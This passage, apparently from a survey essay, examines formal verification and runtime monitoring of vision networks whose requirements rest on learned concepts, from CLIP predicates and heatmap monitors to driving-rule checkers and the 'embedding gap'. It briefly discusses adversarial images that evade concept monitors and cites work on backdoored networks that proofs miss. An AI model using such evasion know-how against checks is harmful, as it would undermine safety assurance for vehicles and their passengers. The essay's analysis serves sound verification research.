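Elboher and colleagues tested the pipeline on bird photographs and a table of 1,000 German credit applicants. They judged the translations by hand. The language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini, named the right object or column in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 100%. For the credit data, identifying the column and operation nearly completes the translation, because each attribute has a fixed column.

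Finding the object in a photograph was much harder. The team varied how much description the parser passed on ("the left cat" or just "cat") and how confident the detector had to be. The looser confidence setting kept less certain boxes, then dropped any box that fully contained another.

| Description | Detector setting | Correct location |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Loose | 55% |
| Detailed | Strict | 23% |
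| Minimal | Loose | 55% |
| Minimal | Strict | 38% |
| At least one of the four | | 83% |

A user could reach the 83% by looking at all four proposals and picking the right one. An automatic pipeline would need another way to choose. In the remaining 17% of cases, no setting found the object.

These figures concern only the translation. The paper gives just one verifier result, a counterexample found when checking whether partly covering the "purple thorns" in a photograph with purple flowers could change the prediction. It reports no successful proof and no totals for proofs and counterexamples, and it doesn't name the verifier. An ordinary adversarial attack confined to the box might have found the same counterexample. Holding most of the pixels fixed should make proofs easier, but the experiments don't show whether a verifier can complete one for this ResNet18. A version for audio, with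 requirements such as detecting a siren over louder drilling, exists only as a design.

### When the box is wrong

Suppose the constraint allows pixels inside the detected box to take any value. If the box contains the whole beak and part of the head, a proof still covers the beak, because images in which only the beak changes belong to the larger set. If the box contains only half the beak, the proof covers only that half. If the detector has boxed a branch, the proof is still valid, but it shows only that painting over the branch doesn't change the label, which is irrelevant to the beak.

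A misplaced box probably makes a proof more likely, since a good bird classifier should depend less on the background than on the bird. Detection errors would therefore tend to produce false reassurance. An oversized box may instead produce a misleading counterexample, in which the changed pixels all lie on the head, so the user has to check where the image changed.

Elboher and colleagues write that their interface does not sacrifice soundness or completeness. That is true of the pixel constraint, but only the user's approval connects the constraint to the sentence. Still, anyone can see whether a box surrounds a beak, which is a real advantage over focus regions because nobody can look at a region of a 512-dimensional embedding space. However, someone has to inspect every photograph, and a proof for one photograph does not apply to the next.

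### Comparing an image with a typical pattern

A deployed network receives images that nobody has inspected. Hu and colleagues check them with semantic heatmaps, grids of strength predicates. With the 18 RIVAL10 concepts, the grid has 18 × 18 = 324 cells, and the cell for wheels and ears contains 1 if wheels > ears holds and 0 otherwise. The grid encodes a ranking of the 18 concepts, so every image satisfies exactly 153 of the predicates unless two concepts tie.

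A summary heatmap gives the share of a group of images that satisfies each predicate. For each class, the monitor has one summary for correct classifications and one for faulty ones. From each summary, it keeps as a pattern only the predicates that hold for at least 60% of the group. It then measures each pattern's overlap with the new image's grid, dividing the number of shared predicates by the number that appear in either. Suppose the image has 153 predicates and shares 120 of them with the pattern for correct trucks, which has 140. The overlap is 120 / (153 + 140 − 120) = 0.69. If the pattern for faulty trucks has 130 predicates and shares 100 with the image, its overlap is only 0.55, so the monitor accepts the image.

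The detailed results for adversarial attacks are reasonably consistent with Hu and colleagues' overall figure of about 80% accuracy. Excluding one attack that ResNet18 mostly withstood, the monitor caught 63% to 74% of attacked images and accepted 79% to 95% of clean ones.

The monitor reportedly caught only 16.3% of ordinary misclassifications overall, while accepting 95.1% of correct classifications. For the ten individual classes, the reported share of misclassifications caught ranges from 50% to 100%. The overall figure is lower than all of these, so it can't be their average and must come from some other calculation or contain a mistake. The class figures are not reliable either, because the test used only a quarter of ResNet18's 163 errors, or about four per class. For horses, the monitor also rejected 92% of the correct classifications.

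Running CLIP alongside ResNet18 and raising an alarm whenever their predictions differ would have caught at least the 145 ResNet18 errors on images that CLIP classified correctly. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow for this, whereas the heatmap needs only the affine map from ResNet18's embedding.

The attacks also expose a weakness in simpler monitors. Among attacked images that ResNet18 labelled as trucks, most of the predicates expected of trucks held, so a monitor that checked only rules like "truck implies wheels > ears" would probably have accepted many of them. The attacks were detectable from the more irregular pattern among concepts unrelated to trucks.

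Subtracting the heatmap for one group of images from the heatmap for another can also help with debugging. Values for several predicates about wheels and text differed by 0.25 to 0.45 between trucks misclassified because of the encoder and trucks classified correctly. Only eight trucks were misclassified for this reason, so a difference of 0.25 amounts to two photographs.

### SemaLens: one example and several plans

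Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a longer process for turning English requirements into monitors. In the first part, REACT, a language model would list several precise readings of an ambiguous sentence. The user would reject the wrong ones by looking at example scenarios, and an existing tool would translate the remaining one into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The second part, SemaLens, uses CLIP to decide whether the terms in the formula are true of an image.

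In the worked example, an experimental NASA rover must eventually reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. The formula has two terms, on_path and cone_encounter. Each is true of an image if the CLIP similarity between the image and a matching caption exceeds 0.4. A small automaton uses these values to check the requirement image by image. In the sequence shown, it marks the requirement as satisfied from the third image onwards.

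This monitor can confirm that the rover has arrived, but it can't establish a violation while the rover is stuck, because the cone may still appear later. Adding a deadline to the requirement would fix that. The 0.4 threshold is harder to judge. It presumably refers to a score on another scale, because Kazmierczak and colleagues measured average similarities below 0.2 even for visible concepts. Outdoor light is also a concern because Hu and colleagues found that the same type of CLIP model was only 14.8% accurate under changes in conditions such as brightness.

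Mavridou and colleagues call their work a research idea paper, and it contains no measurements of how well the chain works. The SemaLens module for explaining and debugging networks builds on the methods of Mangal, Hu and their colleagues. Two other modules were still planned, one to generate test images and one to measure which features a test set covers.

### Editing images to test a requirement

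Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) have since built a test generator, *SeFaR*, much like the planned one. It starts from images on which the network already behaves correctly and edits details that should make no difference. An earlier method, *RBT4DNN* (2025), instead prompts an image generator with the condition of a requirement and checks whether the network behaves as required on the resulting images.

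One requirement is that a car must not accelerate if there is a vehicle within 10 metres in front of it in the same lane. The colour of that vehicle is irrelevant. If x is the original image and x′ the edited one, the test is:

if the requirement holds for x, it must also hold for x′.

In SeFaR, the user arranges the irrelevant features in trees, such as vehicle, then colour, then green or blue. An image-editing model changes one feature at a time, and the network runs on the edited image. When the network fails, a vision-language model compares the two images and describes what changed. SeFaR groups similar descriptions and explores the most common ones in the next round. This process found that teal vehicles caused failures, although nobody had listed teal.

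Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network trained in the CARLA simulator, an object detector for a NASA rover and a network that marks rocks in photographs of Mars. For each feature they edited 100 images ten times. Some of the failure rates were:

| Requirement | Edited feature | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | Blue vehicle | 11.3% |
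| | Truck | 10.5% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Both | 51.3% |
| | Whole background | 90.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |

They conclude that combined changes make failures more likely. The lighting results fit this, but green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

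On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. That average excludes combinations with no failures in the first round, including background changes for four of the seven driving requirements, so the rate across all the combinations tried would be lower.

An edit is a fair test only if the requirement's condition still holds afterwards. It did in 93.4% of cases, according to trained classifiers and, for Mars, a model that answers questions about images. The lowest share was 71.4%, for edits to the density of trees in scenes with a green light. After looking at samples, Mozumder and colleagues attribute this to errors by the classifiers rather than problems with the edits. But SeFaR counts failures without first checking the condition. If the 6.6% of edits that did not pass the check all led to failures, they would account for about two fifths of the 16.3% failure rate.

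The editing model may also leave traces that cause the network to fail regardless of which feature was edited. Using the model to reproduce each image unchanged and counting the resulting failures would show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.

### Objects, relations and time

Languages that start from a list of detected objects can express positions and changes over time, which Con_spec cannot. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces a spatio-temporal perception logic for recorded video. One of the paper's requirements is that every new object receives a class within one second and keeps that class until the object disappears. In a street recording, a detector broke this rule by labeling the same person a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian two frames later. The logic can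 also compare regions, for example by requiring a car's box to overlap its earlier position by at least 10%.

Many such checks don't need correct labels. They test whether the detector is consistent, so one that calls a cyclist a pedestrian in every frame passes. Checking the full logic can be slow, but a computer can check part of it in polynomial time.

A scene graph records relations explicitly. Its nodes are things such as cars, lanes and signs, and its edges are relations such as "is in" or "controls traffic of". Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, combine queries on these graphs with temporal logic. In *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, the accompanying code, a stop sign applies to the car if the lanes controlled by stop signs include the car's own lane:

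|stopSignLanes ∩ egoLanes| > 0

Once this becomes true, the car must stop before it passes the sign. Three leading systems for the CARLA simulator broke the rule on 22 of 30 runs. On average, they violated 71% of all the properties at least once.

Each of these queries describes a single moment, and the temporal formula receives only true or false. It therefore can't distinguish following one van too closely for two moments from being too close to a van at one moment and to another car at the next. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) adds variables that refer to the same object over time. With them, the language can express 110 of the 114 applicable sections of Virginia's driving code, up from 87.

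The simulator supplied the scene graphs, so nobody had to define a stop sign in pixels. On a real road, a learned model has to build the scene graph from images. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 to report whether vehicles, people and bicycles were to the left, in front or to the right of the car, and how far away they were. Its F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.74 when the team asked yes-or-no questions, and to 0.93 when they also marked each object with its true bounding box.

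They then monitored three rules on 199 real driving sequences. One required the car to brake if it was travelling at 25 miles per hour or more with something within 25 metres for two consecutive moments. The monitors found 27 of the 34 violations and raised four false alarms. They also correctly accepted 560 cases, but the car was fast enough for the rule to apply in only 23 of these. The false alarm rate was therefore 4 in 27, or about 15%, among cases where the car was fast enough and there was no violation. One of the missed violations involved a vehicle almost exactly 40 metres away, which the model placed just beyond the limit.

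## What does a proof over a learned concept establish?

Suppose a verifier has proved that a car brakes for stop signs, with a learned predicate P in place of the words "the image shows a stop sign". The statement it has literally proved is:

for every image x in B: if P(x) is true, then f(x) = brake

B is the input scope, f is the network under verification, and P is a function with fixed weights. The proof does not depend on the name P's developers gave it. Likewise, the rule in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* that "black wings" excludes "white wings" constrains only the model's predictions, whatever colour the bird's wings actually are.

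To conclude that the car brakes for stop signs, one needs several further claims:

- P is true of images that show a stop sign.
- The images from the car's camera lie in B.
- The rule is not vacuous, so P is true of some images in B.
- The software in the car computes the same function as the f in the proof.

The last claim can fail because of what *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the implementation gap. Verifiers read a copy of the network in a standard file format, and developers produce this copy largely by hand, without verifying the conversion. Rounding widens the gap. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one team that found inputs for which rounding breaks a property proved over exact real numbers, and another that built networks with backdoors that such proofs can't detect. Better tools could narrow this gap. The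 claims about P and B are harder to establish because they concern stop signs and photographs, so nobody can check them from the weights alone.

### How many stop signs can the car miss?

Take a photograph of a stop sign for which f does not brake. If P were true of it and it lay in B, it would be a counterexample, and the proof rules those out. So either P is false for this photograph ("silent") or the photograph lies outside B. As shares of all photographs of stop signs, this gives

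missed ≤ silent + outside.

If P doesn't fire on 2% of the photographs and 5% lie outside B, the car misses at most 7%. If 1% are in both groups, counting them once lowers the bound to 6%. False alarms by P don't affect the bound, since they can only make the car brake needlessly.

The bound also shows when a rule is vacuous. If P is never true in B, every photograph either lies outside B or makes P false, so the sum is at least 100% and the bound is useless. In the example, at least 93% of the photographs lie in B and make P true.

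Both figures are shares of images with stop signs, so the rarity of stop signs does not make them look better, as it does the γ in Cheng and colleagues' guarantee. However, they are shares of photographs, not of signs. A car takes many photographs of a sign as it approaches, and recognising the sign in a few of them may be enough. But it may also miss a badly faded sign in every one. If the car photographs each sign equally often, a 7% miss rate could mean that it recognises every sign at least once, or that it misses 7% of signs entirely.

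Most Con_spec rules have the predicate after the arrow, and for these rules the errors that matter are P's false alarms. Suppose the proved rule is "if f brakes, P is true". If f brakes on an image in B that has no stop sign, then P is true on that image, which is a false alarm. Among images without a stop sign, the share on which f brakes is therefore at most P's false-alarm share plus the share outside B.

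Both terms disappear when a requirement has an exact formula. For example, Boetius and Leue construct auxiliary networks that express monotonicity exactly, and they cover the network's whole input domain.

### Two measured numbers

A proof cannot establish either percentage. Proving that P rarely misses a stop sign would require a formula for "shows a stop sign", which P was meant to replace. Proving that few photographs lie outside B would require a mathematical description of the photographs a car will encounter, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that such a description is usually unavailable.

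Measurements have sampling error. If P does not hold for 20 of 1,000 photographs, the true share could plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.1%. The figures also apply only to the conditions in the photographs. In fog, P might not hold for 20% of stop signs, and 40% might lie outside B. The limit would then rise from 7% to 60%, even though the proof would still be valid. A different camera can also change the figures. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy after accounting for the whole image-recognition chain, including camera noise and image processing.

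The percentages are nearly meaningless against an attacker, because they are averages over photographs that nobody chose for their difficulty, and an attacker will look for images among the 7%. Dankworth, Schwalbe and colleagues point to earlier work in which small changes to an image misled concept-based tools too. Someone who finds a sticker that keeps P from activating can put it on many signs.

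A more basic objection to the bound is that measuring the silent share requires labelled photographs of stop signs, and an engineer could run f on those photographs directly. If f fails to brake for 80 out of 10,000, the estimated miss rate is 0.8%, which is far more informative than a limit of 7%, and the proof does not improve this estimate.

The proof still covers every image in B for which P is true, including images nobody has taken. An attacker therefore can't succeed by fooling f alone, but must make P false or push the image out of B. A monitor in the car can also check whether an image lies in B without a label. If the car slows down or hands over control whenever an image lies outside B, unnoticed misses are at most the 2% where P is false.

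### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, examine how a proof about a network can become part of a proof about the system around it. Let e be the function that turns real-world quantities into the network's inputs, and u the function that turns its outputs back into real-world quantities. The argument needs three lemmas:

1. The system is safe if the component made up of e, the network and u has a property Φ, stated in real-world terms.
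2. The component has Φ if the network has a property Ξ, stated in terms of its input and output numbers.
3. The network has Ξ.

People can prove lemma 1 in an interactive theorem prover, which checks a proof as a person builds it, and a network verifier can prove lemma 3. Neither tool suits lemma 2, because network verifiers can't handle arbitrary code in e and u, and writing out Ξ for thousands of inputs in an interactive prover is impractical. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for lemma 2 the embedding gap.

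Their tool, also called Vehicle, closes the gap for a simple car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways, and a network corrects its sideways velocity using the last two readings of its position. Let p be the current reading, q the previous one and v the network's output. If p and q are both within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road, the network must satisfy

|v + 2p − q| < 1.25.

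The network receives positions from −4 to 4 metres rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, so p = 8a − 4 and q = 8b − 4, where a and b are its actual inputs. Vehicle makes these substitutions automatically. One of the two resulting queries asks the solver Marabou for values of a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625 with

16a − 8b + v ≥ 5.25.

If neither query has a solution, the network meets the requirement. The interactive proof then establishes that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

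The step from metres to network inputs works because someone can write down p = 8a − 4. For a camera, e would have to describe how a street becomes an array of pixels, including the sunlight, the lens and the paint on the sign. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is not easily applicable to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria for correctness. A learned predicate can replace the missing formula in Φ, but then measurements have to replace lemma 2.

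The car proof also depends on measurement, since someone has to establish that the sensor error stays below 0.25. Engineers can check this error in a single physical quantity with a better instrument, but checking a stop-sign predicate requires someone to judge what each picture shows.

Vehicle stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every network file used in a proof, and the proof fails if someone retrains the network. A specification that contains a learned predicate P needs a hash of P as well, because retraining P can change what counts as a stop sign even when the text of the rule stays the same.

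Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study the embedding gap for sentences. They train small classifiers to recognise, for example, questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. They then draw regions around the embeddings of known questions and try to prove that the classifier gives every point in a region the same label. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new questions. In one comparison, a verifier succeeded for at least 88% of the tiny cubes around individual sentences, but for no more than 6% of the other purely geometric regions. Regions drawn around a sentence and its rephrasings balanced provability and coverage better. In the stop-sign case, enlarging B likewise lowers the outside share, but the proof fails once B is too large.

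A verified region can also contain sentences with a different meaning from the one intended. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the chat partner was human, and it produced a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If the new question's embedding lies in the verified region, the classifier provably gives it the wrong label. They call this an embedding error, and no verifier will report it because the classifier satisfies the rule.

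The harm from an embedding error depends on the rule. If the classifier provably blocks everything in a region, a harmless sentence embedded there by mistake gets blocked. If it provably lets everything in the region through, a dangerous sentence embedded there gets through with a proof that appears to certify it. Similarly, mistaking a billboard for something in a region where the car provably brakes delays the passengers by a few seconds, but mistaking a stop sign for something in a region where the car provably keeps its speed could kill someone.

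### Independent predicates and cheap ones

Once the verifier proves the stop-sign rule, f can miss a sign in B only if P misses it too, so f misses no more of these signs than P does. Suppose f originally misses 4% of the stop signs in B and P, a separate detector, misses 2%. Then P is right and f is wrong on at least 2% of the signs, so there are counterexamples for the verifier to find. If the developers retrain f until the proof succeeds, f will miss at most 2% of the signs.

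This requires a predicate that can disagree with f. Xie and colleagues advise using different training data, which should help, but they did not measure how often their networks made the same mistakes. The drawback is that the solver has to encode the detector along with f.

Verification takes much less computation when the predicate reads f's own embedding, because the verifier doesn't have to analyze the encoder and each rule for ResNet18 becomes a linear program. But suppose that in 3% of stop-sign photographs, perhaps with the sun behind the sign, the encoder produces the same embedding as for an empty road. P is then false, and f does not brake. The rule still holds for these photographs, so even a perfect verifier won't find a counterexample among them. The plane whose mapped embedding CLIP classified as a ship shows how an encoder's mistake can carry over to the predicate.

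The bound still holds in this case if someone measures the silent share for this predicate. That share will be at least 3%. An engineer who took the share from CLIP's performance on the original images would get a bound that is too low, because CLIP may detect the signs that f's encoder has lost.

Reading P from an earlier layer of f costs more to verify and helps only with errors that arise after that layer.

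Developers could also prove the rule with the small predicate P and run a separate detector on recorded drives. Whenever the detector reports a sign and P does not, a person looks at the image. The detector can be as large as the developers like because it never enters the solver. This method would reveal many of the encoder's failures, but it would underestimate the share of signs that P misses because it can't find signs that both miss.

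### Reading a counterexample

A counterexample proves that the formal rule fails, but someone still has to find out why. The possible causes call for different repairs:

| What the check shows | What needs repair |
|---|---|
| The deployed network obeys the rule on this input | The model of the network used in the proof |
| No realistic image seems to produce this input | The input scope |
| The image shows no stop sign | The predicate |
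| The image shows a stop sign and the car should brake | The network |
| The image shows a stop sign but the car should not brake | The specification |

The easiest way to check a counterexample is to run the deployed software on it. Cordeiro and colleagues report that some counterexamples from verifiers that use real numbers disappear when the same network is run with rounded arithmetic, even on benchmarks from the verification competition.

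If the counterexample is a vector in embedding space, the next step is to look for an image that produces it, either by comparing the vector with the embeddings of known photographs or by changing a photograph's pixels until its embedding comes close to the vector. Finding a realistic image shows that the counterexample corresponds to a possible input. A failed search doesn't show that no such image exists, so it is weak grounds for shrinking the scope.

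A person then has to judge what the image shows, which can be difficult with the small colourless images that current solvers can handle. If the image contains a stop sign that the car has to obey, f is at fault. If it contains a red balloon, P is at fault, and retraining f to obey the rule would teach it to brake for red balloons. f and P can also both be wrong about the same image, for example if "red" is true of a stop sign that an attack has turned grey and f also fails to recognise the sign by its shape.

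The specification can be wrong even when P and f are both right. Xie and colleagues' example rule requires the command "decelerate" whenever a stop sign is in view. Under this rule, a car that has stopped correctly could not drive on while the sign was still in view, and the verifier would report its "accelerate" command as a violation. Adding the car's speed or recent movements to the rule would fix this.

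Counterexamples reveal only the cases in which P is true and f does not brake. Fixing every counterexample therefore does not change the part of the bound that comes from signs P misses.

### Who decides what the concept means?

Mangal and colleagues describe their verification as sound only with respect to the interpretation that rep, the concept representation map, gives to the predicates. They check this interpretation statistically and expect it to improve as developers train larger vision-language models on more data. Any proof about a physical system likewise depends on an interpretation. Vehicle's car proof assumes that the number called "position" matches the car's actual position.

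The expected improvement has limits. A new version of CLIP has new concept directions, so every proof has to be repeated, although that takes only seconds per rule for a linear head. Newer encoders still often confuse which object has which colour. And if the predicate is computed from f's embedding, a better vision-language model can't restore information that f's encoder has discarded.

A sceptic could describe the same proofs as consistency checks between two learned systems, with "stop sign" as just a label that helps people remember which function is which. Xie and colleagues tested one property that is explicitly a consistency check, namely that two networks give nearly the same output on every input. Such a check can still be useful, because any disagreement exposes an error. Agreement is weaker evidence, even when proved for every input, because both systems could make the same mistake,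 especially if they learned from similar data.

The sceptic can agree with Mangal and colleagues on everything that has been proved and still dispute how closely P matches the human concept. Only a comparison with people's judgments can settle that.

But people's judgments differ too. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators whether 290 altered sentences still deserved their original labels. Each annotator thought most of them did, but the two often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement score was only 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement. Casadio and colleagues partly blame an ambiguous definition of the label. Stop signs are less ambiguous than sentences, but annotators could still disagree about a sign lying in the back of a truck or half covered in snow. The silent share depends on how they label such cases.

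Casadio and colleagues want researchers to report embedding errors alongside the share of regions verified and how well those regions cover new sentences. A regulator could go further and decide what the predicate means. If it issued an official reference network, as Xie and colleagues suggest, the predicate would be right by definition, but other drivers would still respond to the signs as they see them. The regulator could instead label a large set of photographs, including the disputed ones, and set limits for the silent and outside shares. Manufacturers could then use any predicate that met the limits and replace it when they had a better one. The regulator would have to keep some photographs secret so that developers couldn't train their predicates on them.
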